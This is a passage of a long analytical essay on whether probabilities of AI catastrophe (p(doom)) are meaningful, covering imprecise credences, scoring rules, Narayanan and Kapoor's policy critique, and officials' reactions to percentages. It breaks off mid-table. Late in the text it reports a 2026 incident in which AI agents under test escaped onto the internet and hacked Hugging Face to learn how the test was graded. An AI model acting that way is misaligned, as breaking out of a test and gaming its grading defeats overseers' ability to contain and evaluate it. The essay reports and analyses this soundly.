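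The disagreement disappears if the catastrophe costs 10,000 units. The precaution is then worth taking above a threshold probability of 0.01%, and even the most sceptical member, at 0.1%, expects doing nothing to cost 10 units, so all three rules require the full precaution. If the catastrophe cost only 3 units, every member would advise doing nothing. A range from 0.1% to 25% affects the decision only when the threshold lies inside it, which here means that the catastrophe costs between 4 and 1,000 times as much as the precaution.

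*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related argument that even a low probability of AI disaster is enough to take the risk seriously if the possible loss is big enough. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials behind them. By the same reasoning, someone could demand anything by imagining a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The essay replies that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the percentages, but the public's median was 1 in 30 million when people answered in odds. A committee member who accepted that figure would reject a precaution even against a loss of 10,000 units. The argument therefore depends heavily on the lowest probability in the range.

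It depends even more on the precaution working. Suppose a pause would change the chance of catastrophe by anything from 5 percentage points down to 1 point up. If the catastrophe costs 10,000 units and the pause costs 1, the pause is worth between +499 and −101 units. Raising the cost of the catastrophe increases both the possible gain and the possible loss, so it never brings the committee into agreement. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, describes how a precaution might increase the risk. A frightening accident leads governments to attempt a ban, research funding dries up, and someone eventually builds a powerful system anyway, with outdated methods of controlling it. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear energy, where the reaction to accidents left countries running older and less safe reactors.

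### A sure gain of five dollars

Elga objects that nobody can say how to act on imprecise credences. He imagines a bookmaker who offers you two bets on a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. On Bet A, you lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false. Right after you decide on Bet A, the bookmaker offers Bet B, on which you win $15 if the claim is true and lose $10 if it is false. You know the whole plan in advance, care only about the money, and will learn nothing about the claim between the two bets. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5.

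If your credence is exact, you will never refuse both bets, because Bet A is attractive if the chance of rain is below 60% and Bet B is attractive if it is above 40%. If your credence runs from 10% to 80%, however, the expected value of Bet A ranges from −$5 to +$12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to +$10. E-admissibility and maximality, applied to each bet as it arrives, then permit you to refuse A and B in turn. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would do this, though he admits that he has no further argument and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly.

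He also rejects three obvious repairs. The first is to bet as if your credence were 45%, the middle of the range, but then you have exact betting prices, and it is hard to see why an exact credence would be any worse. The second is to let refusing Bet A narrow your range to between 60% and 80%, so that you then accept Bet B. But in that case, people who put on a rain poncho because they were undecided would have to become more confident of rain just because they were wearing it. The third is to plan to accept Bet B whenever you have refused Bet A. Elga replies that Bet B has the same consequences for you whether or not you were offered Bet A, so it can't be optional in one case and compulsory in the other.

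Elga later withdrew part of this argument. In his 2010 paper, he had said that gamma-maximin permits you to refuse both bets. In Elga (2012), *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, he calls that claim incorrect and credits other philosophers with showing that the rule can require you to take both. You would refuse either bet alone, because each could have a negative expected value. But if you look ahead, you know that you would accept B after accepting A, to lock in the $5, and that you would refuse B after refusing A and get nothing. So you accept A, then B. Chandler also argues that Elga has not made his case against imprecision.

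Other philosophers accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Levi accepted this because he thought the alternative made judgements of probability too rigid over time. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that permit refusing both. *Combining Bets* (2008), a philosopher's blog post from before Elga's paper, reaches a narrower conclusion, that it can be reasonable to refuse A and reasonable to refuse B but unreasonable to refuse the pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even the lack of any good decision rule would not show that imprecise beliefs are faulty. People who find some goods impossible to compare run into the same trouble with sequences of choices, yet few conclude that all goods must be comparable.

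The dispute continues. Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, reposted Elga's paper on a forum in July 2026 and strongly agreed with it. For decisions about AI, the objection works best as a warning against considering each decision separately. A government might reject a safety programme that pays off only if the danger is real, and a month later reject an investment that pays off only if it isn't, though the two together were certain to produce a net gain. If ministers had considered both together, every probability in their range would have favoured approving the pair.

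### When learning widens the range, or does nothing

Learning usually makes people's beliefs more definite, but with a credal set it can make them less definite, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White gives an example. Suppose your credence in "yes" on a yes-or-no question runs from 10% to 80%. Someone who knows the answer paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, writes the correct answer on the heads side and the other answer on the tails side, and tosses it. Before you look, your credence in heads is exactly 50%.

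The coin lands with "yes" showing. It has therefore landed heads if the true answer is "yes", and tails otherwise, so your credence in heads must now equal your credence in "yes", 10% to 80%. If "no" had been showing, your credence in heads would have become 20% to 90%. White finds this absurd, because you knew beforehand that your exact 50% would widen into one of these ranges whichever word you saw, yet you seem to learn nothing about the toss from seeing a word when you don't know whether it is true.

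Each member of the committee reasons correctly, however. A member who puts "yes" at 10% will put heads at 10% after seeing "yes" and at 90% after seeing "no", and these average 50%, as they should. The word is irrelevant only to a member who puts "yes" at exactly 50%. The members now disagree about heads because they already disagreed about the question, and the toss has connected heads to its answer.

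Dilation causes problems when people have to act. Suppose you could win $12 if the coin landed heads and lose $10 if it landed tails. Before you look, the bet has an expected value of $1. After you look, its lowest expected value is −$7.80 or −$5.60, depending on the word. Someone who follows gamma-maximin would then refuse the bet, so they should pay up to $1 now to avoid looking. Elga raises this objection to the rule that avoids the problem with his two bets. It is strange for a rational person to pay to avoid relevant information, and this is probably the best reason not to adopt gamma-maximin as a general policy for AI.

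Belief inertia is the opposite problem. Suppose a person's credal set for AI catastrophe runs from 0% to 100%, and they learn something five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The member at 50% moves up to 83%, but the member at 17% moves up to 50% and takes its place. The members at 0% and 100% can't move at all, so the range stays at 0% to 100% however much evidence of this kind the person gets. Someone who literally meant "it could be anything" could therefore never learn anything about the subject, which makes this humble-sounding position closed-minded in practice.

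Walley thought that no conclusions should follow from total ignorance, but that people only slightly short of it can still learn. With the range from 0.1% to 25%, the same evidence raises the lower probability to 0.5% and the upper to 62.5%. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that a range of 0% to 100% is never a legitimate state of belief. But people whose set includes every credence compatible with their evidence can't cut off the ends just because they are inconvenient. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* argues that inertia is a general problem for them, while Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) argues that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it.

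A sceptic may also ask why the range should end at exactly 0.1% and 25%, since two arbitrary numbers hardly seem better than one. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends are arbitrary and that real beliefs are vaguer than any set of probabilities, but thinks a set is still less arbitrary than a single figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical answer that a model of belief should be only as complicated as the problem requires, just as we ignore the moon when calculating the path of a cannonball but include it when predicting tides.

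### Scoring a range

Forecasters can improve at giving exact probabilities because researchers can score their forecasts. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.09 for saying 10%, and 0.10 for saying either 0% or 20%. Statisticians call a score "strictly proper" if people always expect to do best by reporting exactly what they believe.

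In 2012, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed that no single-number score can be strictly proper for imprecise forecasts, so tournaments can't use one to reward people for reporting their ranges honestly, as they can for exact probabilities. Philosophers have since looked for ways around this. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler describe a weaker property that a score for ranges can have, and Ben Levinstein argues that the problem arises only for beliefs that are definitely a range, not for beliefs that are merely unsettled.

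This is a serious disadvantage in geopolitical forecasting, where Friedman and colleagues found that rounding discarded information. It matters less for forecasts of extinction by 2100, which nobody will score. DiGiovanni points out that the success of exact forecasts on questions that resolve within a year or so doesn't settle how exact people should be about a new kind of event.

### Does the evidence favour any number?

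In part of his paper, Grossi shows how easily an honest calculation about AI can give different results. He takes a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which humanity has four chances to survive. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people may ban the research, powerful AI may have harmless goals, or people may detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. Someone with no idea about any of them might give each a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, and so put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

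Grossi then observes that the best way to watch over powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI has harmless goals. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on this, oversight has a 75% chance of failing once harmless goals have failed, and the total rises to about 9.4%. Counting a successful ban as another form of oversight raises it to 10.4%. But there may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If all of them together have a 50% chance of failing, the original 6.25% falls to 3.1%. If there are four, each with a 50% chance of failing, it falls to 0.39%, almost exactly the superforecasters' final median. The person in this story is equally ignorant throughout, but the answer varies by a factor of 27.

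Grossi goes too far in concluding that unknown ways to survive prevent us from giving either a specific number or a range. In his arithmetic, an extra chance to survive can only lower the total, so 6.25% remains an upper limit if the first four figures are right. He may be right that unknown factors might change those figures too, but then the problem is that the figures came from treating ignorance as a 50% chance. Someone with evidence about any of the four could give a better estimate.

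The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even a reasoner with infinite computing power would not arrive at a single figure that everyone should accept. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable ways of modelling the world give about the same figure, given the evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, because astronomers share a theory of orbits and each observation narrows the estimate. On AI, people start from rival theories that can each account for everything that has happened so far.

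The argument rests on the rule that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is on one theory than on the other. If both theories predict another year of impressive products and no catastrophe, the ratio is close to 1. Someone who began at odds of 1 to 3 in favour of the gloomy theory and someone who began at 1 to 999 will both stay close to where they began. Evidence can even increase disagreement. When a new AI system finds many unknown security flaws, one person concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than our control over them, and another that the scare will make governments act in time. If one person's committee includes members with each view, the news will widen that person's range, much as White's coin does.

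The essay's second argument is that if "doom" means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can prove that it has happened, because people might always recover later. Any workable test must therefore misjudge some futures, and people with different theories will choose different tests. This problem affects only such sweeping definitions. Somebody could in principle count the survivors to check whether extinction, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, had happened.

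One reader objected that intelligent aliens on a planet never hit by a meteor could still see a moon-sized one approaching and use physics to predict that it would kill them. The reader also thought that an ideal reasoner with enough patience could settle the question of AI from what we already know about algorithms, economics and politics. The essay's defence is that the aliens would agree about how impacts work, while people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism, and thinking longer cannot produce evidence that distinguishes their theories.

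Both sides of this question can find support in the institute's argument between the worried group and the sceptics. Each group could name events that would change its mind, so not all the likelihood ratios are 1. The essay recommends looking for such events and agreeing beforehand on what they would mean. But even the best of these events would barely narrow the gap between the groups by 2030, so agreement will probably come too late to help anyone who must decide this decade.

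The essay ends by calling the appeal of a single objective estimate "a desire to outsource our existential fear to the comfort of a single number". That is a guess about psychology, and the essay's mathematics doesn't support it. The mathematics also doesn't show that a person's own credence must be a range. Elga's position allows two rational people with the same evidence to have different credences, as long as each credence is exact. The essay's argument is mainly a problem for anyone who presents a p(doom) as *the* probability.

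### What a single figure can report

Kaplan wrote that making people choose a number does not give them a reason to choose 0.8, even if that is the number they name. If rational people can have imprecise credences, many sincere answers to the question "What's your p(doom)?" are chosen this way. The speaker has a range, but the questioner wants one figure, so the speaker picks one that feels representative or is easy to remember. DiGiovanni argues that even the guess a person prefers when forced to answer need not be what they believe.

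A figure like this is still informative. It rules out much of the scale, and it isn't simply made up, because the speaker would not say 90% or one in a billion tomorrow. But it reflects a choice as well as a belief, and the listener can't separate the two. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is clearer in this respect because it reads naturally as a lower probability, and someone who trusts him can use it in any decision whose threshold is below 10%.

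The number the speaker chooses can then determine what the listener does. Suppose the speaker's credence runs from 0.1% to 25%, and the catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as taking a fully effective precaution, so the precaution is worth taking above 5%. A trusting listener takes the precaution if the speaker happens to say 10% but does nothing if the speaker says 3%, although both numbers fit the speaker's beliefs and evidence equally well.

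## Can a probability of AI catastrophe be justified to a sceptic?

A listener who trusts a speaker can act on the speaker's number, but a sceptic wants to know why that number is better than any other. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. A sceptic can accept that Irving sincerely believes this and still ask why a government should act on his estimate instead of the superforecasters' 0.38%.

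In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither figure has the support a government would need. They object only to using these numbers in public policy. They don't mind academics forecasting AI risk, they think forecasts may help companies, and they largely agree that one-off events can have probabilities. A government is different because it can force other people to bear the consequences of its guesses.

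### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three things that could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability: records of similar events, a reliable theory, or the judgement of someone with a good track record. They think all three are missing for human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call the reference class. The choice of class might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro in 2015 could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference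 classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even plentiful records may not help us estimate the chance of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a roughly constant factor. Extending this trend to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the recorded attacks cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers about seven more. If the true trend bends down slightly, the chance falls by a factor of 1,000 or more. AI has caused far fewer recorded deaths, and today's systems may be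 a poor guide to the ones people fear.

A good theory can justify a probability without records of past cases. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two in three. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is smashing six busts of Napoleon, one after another, to find a jewel hidden in one of them. Asteroids are the nearest real case. Astronomers can infer how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain, but they are unsure how much the brain uses, and the answer wouldn't show whether people would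 stay in control.

One reader of the essay pointed out another difference. Astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact without accounting for human action, so a government can see the risk if it does nothing. The same can't be done for AI, because without human action there would be no AI. Companies also make their systems more controllable to sell them, so it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean. Probabilities of AI catastrophe can still be useful, contrary to the reader's conclusion, because a forecaster can use current laws and company practices as the baseline and estimate how a new policy would change the risk. But most published figures have no stated baseline.

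The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave for their forecasts, and found speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks that forecasters must allow for the chance that their own model is wrong. No model can supply that chance, so even a forecaster with a good model has to guess in part.

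### What a track record can show

People sometimes trust a forecast that the forecaster can't explain, because the forecaster has usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that you wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who predicted that aliens would land within a year, because skill with elections is no evidence of skill with aliens. They also argue that a track record hardly shows whether someone exaggerates small risks. If forecaster A puts the chance of AI extinction at 1% and forecaster B puts it at one in a million, A may be the worse guide even with the better record.

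They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who make predictions about different sets of events. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is therefore better, and the question is how many forecasts it would take to detect this from their scores.

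Besides the Brier score, which squares the error, they use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Both are strictly proper. The table shows how F and G score on an event whose true probability is 0.1%. The logarithmic scores have their signs reversed, so lower is better in every row.

| Score and forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average |
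|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, F says 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| Brier, G says 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| Logarithmic, F says 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 0.0079 |
| Logarithmic, G says 1% | 4.61 | 0.0101 | 0.0146 |

F wins by a tiny amount 999 times in 1,000, and G wins by much more the other time. On average, F is slightly ahead.

F and G also differ only on the 1% of events with true probabilities below 1%. On those events, F's average advantage is about 0.0025 on the logarithmic score and 0.000033 on the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is 0.000025 and 0.00000033. Luck makes each forecaster's score on a single event vary by roughly 0.3, so it changes the average score over N events by about 0.3 divided by the square root of N. For that change to be as small as F's advantage, N has to be on the order of a hundred million for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the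 Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if someone systematically exaggerates small risks, the error is "simply empirically undetectable".

That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, the luck cancels wherever their forecasts agree, and F has about a 95% chance of outscoring G after roughly 100,000 questions, under either score. You could also ignore the scores and look only at G's forecasts of 1%. If those forecasts were right, about ten of every 1,000 events would happen, but only about five will. This check still takes more questions than one person is likely to answer, but researchers could apply it to a group with a collection of forecasts as large as the one Friedman and colleagues used.

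Checking B's one in a million would be much harder. A forecaster would have to give that probability to about three million events, with none of them happening, before you could be 95% sure that the true rate was that low. As in the case of the aliens, neither check would show whether the forecaster's skill carries over to AI. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions did not show whose extinction estimate to trust. This is a more serious problem for p(doom) than the number of forecasts needed to check it.

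Because its questions would take too long to resolve, the tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method has worked for questions such as the effect of Covid-19 policies. But it assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to predict one another. Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction, because evidence is scarce and anyone in a new tournament can look up the old median and stay close to it.

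### A push towards higher figures

Under the logarithmic score, forecasters who give 0% to an event that then happens get an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Those who say 1% when the true probability is one in a million lose almost nothing. Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses the score partly because of this difference in penalties. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone who has only a rough range for AI risk should therefore report a figure near the top of it.

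Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.1% or 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3.4%, and under a proper scoring rule the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the median may be closer to what we ordinarily mean by a person's true belief.

The mean doesn't exaggerate the risk, though. If you had to draw from one of three urns, picked at random, with those chances of disaster, your overall chance of disaster would be 3.4%, and that is the right figure to base a decision on. It could still mislead a listener who takes it as the forecaster's typical view, because two of the three possibilities are at or below 0.1%. The penalty can't have directly raised the tournament's headline extinction figures, since nobody scored those answers.

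Titotal describes a more likely source of inflated estimates. In the example, someone asks a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The friend has mistaken ignorance about the eruption for evidence that it is fairly likely. People who feel unqualified to rule out an AI catastrophe could make the same mistake.

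Narayanan and Kapoor add that the people who give estimates are not a random sample. Many AI researchers chose the field because they believed AI would change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, which has long worried about extinction. These are fair reasons to suspect a bias, but they don't show how large it is, and other biases push estimates down. Titotal mentions that people avoid distressing information and tend to expect the future to resemble the present. Forecasters in the tournament had also badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

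### Who owes whom a reason

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a bookmaker owes nobody an explanation for odds on the Kentucky Derby because people can decline the bet, whereas a government owes citizens an explanation for a law because they can't decline it. They appeal to the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts open AI models, which anyone can download and run, it needs the forecaster to explain the estimate, because "experts say 10%" doesn't tell people why the experts believe that.

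This is a good argument against relying on a bare number. But a government could give its reasons with or without the number, and the principle doesn't specify how persuasive they must be. Reasonable people also reject the belief that the risk is negligible. A government that lets a company release a dangerous system exposes people to a danger they never agreed to. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the absence of a restriction as the neutral starting point, but someone who thinks the risk is high will see it as a decision that also needs justifying.

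A reader commenting on the essay raised a related objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, how can Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development "are likely to increase x-risk"? That is also a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives their reasons. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, so governments would struggle to keep it in a few hands, and if they succeeded, a single failure could do great harm. These are sensible points, but they rest on neither a reference class nor a precise model, so by the first essay's own standard they can't support "likely". *AI as Normal Technology* makes the more defensible claim that such policies "might" make catastrophic risks worse.

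Their remaining defence is that those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of justifying their estimates, so a bias towards high figures deserves more scrutiny than a bias towards low ones. They would want the same scrutiny applied to low estimates if people used those to argue for restrictions. This position is coherent, but it rests on a view about freedom. The unreliability of the numbers doesn't support it, because the estimates are just as unreliable as grounds for leaving AI alone.

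### A danger nobody can measure

A year before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, argued in *p(doom)* that people who dismiss AI risk because nobody can estimate it are confusing what we can know with what can happen. He noted that we can't calculate the chance that synthetic biology will kill us all either, but we still take precautions against it. Marcus thought that extinction was unlikely and worried more about disasters that would kill, say, 1% of the population.

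This argument refutes anyone who would ignore AI risk until somebody can measure it, but not Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly say that governments should do something. Marcus shows that governments may take precautions without a reliable number, but not how much freedom or money they should give up for those precautions.

Marcus quotes a practical suggestion from Aryeh Englander, then a graduate student writing a dissertation on estimating these risks, who expands on it in a comment. Englander would start from the thresholds at which a decision would change, and do more research only if the range of a rough estimate includes one of them. A sceptic then needs to accept only that the risk is above or below a threshold, which is much easier than accepting 10% rather than 3%.

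Most of the forecasters in the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite as proof of disagreement could still agree on some precautions. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. For superforecasters, the median was 0.38% and the upper quarter began at 1%. So about three quarters of the experts and more than half of the superforecasters would approve a fully effective precaution that was worth taking if the risk is at least 0.25%. A precaution that was worth taking only above 5% would divide the experts, and most superforecasters would oppose it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to averaging the estimates because a shared bias could have raised them all, and that objection applies here too.

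Others argue that governments can't avoid probabilities, because every policy implies one. A government that refuses a cheap precaution against a huge loss seems to be assuming that the loss is very unlikely. But it may have doubted that the precaution would work, or the law may have forbidden it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of violating a principle of liberal democracy. So outsiders can't infer a government's probability from its policy.

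Probability still matters to people who believe that policy should not rest on claims reasonable people could reject. If they thought there was a 20% chance of everyone dying and that a ban on open models would prevent it, they would be unlikely to oppose the ban on that principle. The principle persuades mainly people who already think the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor call Lina Khan's 15% estimate about a thousand times higher than a figure they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

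### Numbers that expose mistakes

People who defend forecasting say that writing down a probability reveals assumptions that words would hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also says that there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because the last two imply a chance of catastrophe of at least one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. If she had said only that catastrophe was "very unlikely" and that an attack would worry her, nobody could have found the mistake.

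She can make her numbers consistent by raising her present estimate to one in 100,000, or by saying that the attack would raise it only to one in 10,000. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either change. Numbers can therefore help two people find where they disagree without giving a third person any reason to side with one of them.

The defenders also say that numbers make people accountable. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while a news site was still running the headline that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with the headline. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters handle this sort of question well, and it was settled within weeks.

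People can also be held to predictions they made in words. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, reviews statements that Pinker, a psychologist sceptical of AI doom, made in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Pinker guessed that bigger models would not get over mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 did. He had given no percentages, but his predictions were specific enough to be wrong. This weakens the case of people who expect no catastrophe because they expect AI to stop improving, but not of those who expect AI to improve greatly and remain safe. The second group's record on AI progress doesn't show whether they are right about safety.

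### Policies for people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and that would help even if the risk were negligible. They would not stop anyone from publishing forecasts, but they want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and they cite the tournament report as a good example. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that only average researchers' guesses. They also prefer forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effect on employment, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them.

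Good milestones for AI forecasts are hard to find. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. A question about jobs would be more informative but harder to settle.

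In 2025 they organised their policies around resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. Many of their proposals, such as reporting rules for AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems, would be useful whether the probability of catastrophe were 0.01% or 50%. In the 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and help for hospitals, schools and power grids in finding their security flaws. They concede that American governments have been bad at this kind of work.

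The approach runs into trouble when a policy reduces one danger but worsens another. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that spreading open models would strengthen society's defences if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend that governments pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. But while a government can slow down later releases, it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If the harm in the bad case would be 50 times the benefit in the ordinary case, the policy is worth the risk only if the chance of the bad case is below about 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation therefore depends on the sceptic's low estimate as much as their opponents' position depends on a high one.

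### What has changed since 2024

In May 2025 Marcus considered extinction by AI vanishingly unlikely, but in July he raised his estimate to "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. Elon Musk's company xAI had just failed to stop its chatbot Grok from posting antisemitic material, and Musk had said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Marcus feared that a powerful and reckless person could put badly controlled AI into billions of robots. A sceptic can examine each of these reasons, but none of them explains why the estimate is 3% instead of 1% or 10%.

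Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) asked in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* how solid people's evidence could be if a single product release changed their view of AI's future. They had in mind readers who had moved towards the authors' own position after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. It is fair to ask the same of Marcus, although he was reacting more to a company's conduct than to its product's abilities.

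Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of their views in 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. *AI as Normal Technology* had argued that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, but these agents did their damage during testing, before anyone had trusted them with anything. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to such risks, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now see an urgent need for technical work and policy to prevent a loss of control.

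They still do not accept p(doom). They still want governments to deal with specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, one at a time. They also think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, since the agents were caught while they were still clumsy and far from causing serious harm. They still think spending on controlling AI systems is more likely to help than spending on giving them the right goals. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, disputes that control alone is enough.

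The incidents do give a sceptic real cases in which AI agents escaped their limits, and no such cases existed in 2024. Researchers can count them and study what went wrong, and may soon be able to give a defensible probability that another will happen within a year. Using them to estimate the probability of extinction would mean extrapolating far beyond the data, as with the terrorist attacks.

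## How do officials react to a percentage?

In September 2026, Hubinger's "more than 10%" reached lawmakers and Pentagon officials. He had posted it in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned from Anthropic and whose post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency", and Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that a growing number of lawmakers were calling for regulation. Pentagon officials dismissed the same warnings as a cyclical panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026).

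Axios suggests that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty among AI researchers, whereas other people compare it with the risk of boarding a plane. If that is right, an official hears a measured failure rate when the researcher meant something closer to "we don't know". But Hubinger also wrote that AI could kill all humans, and Coxon accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Lawmakers might have reacted just as strongly to those words without any percentage. Testing what the percentage adds would require giving similar officials the same judgement, either as a percentage or in words, and comparing what they do.

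### The hostage rescue

US intelligence agencies mostly avoid percentages, partly because they fear misleading the people they brief. In a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint report, the agencies wrote that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it does not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear, which they call the "illusions of rigor" argument, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They derive three predictions from it. If a percentage makes weak evidence look solid, officials who see one should be more willing to approve a risky action. If it gives the analysts' judgement extra weight, officials should see good odds as better and bad odds as worse than they otherwise would. If it makes the question look settled,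 they should be less willing to wait for more information. The third prediction closely resembles the complaint that a p(doom) stops people asking questions.

The researchers surveyed 407 national security officials on two advanced military courses, and more than 95% of those they approached took part. Most were American officers around the rank of colonel, and about a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. Another 3,017 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

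In the first experiment, participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. In the rescue story, ISIS holds three American aid workers. In one version, analysts think it "likely" that the hostages are in a certain compound and "very likely" that, if they are, special forces can bring them out alive. In the other version, the analysts put these chances at 65% and 80%. Both versions add that the analysts' judgements are subjective and rest on incomplete information. The researchers also varied the odds, so that some participants read about a promising mission, some a poor one and some one in between. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how much they supported acting and how much they supported waiting for more information.

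This table gives the change in support for acting when the odds came as numbers instead of words.

| Who answered | What they read | Change in support |
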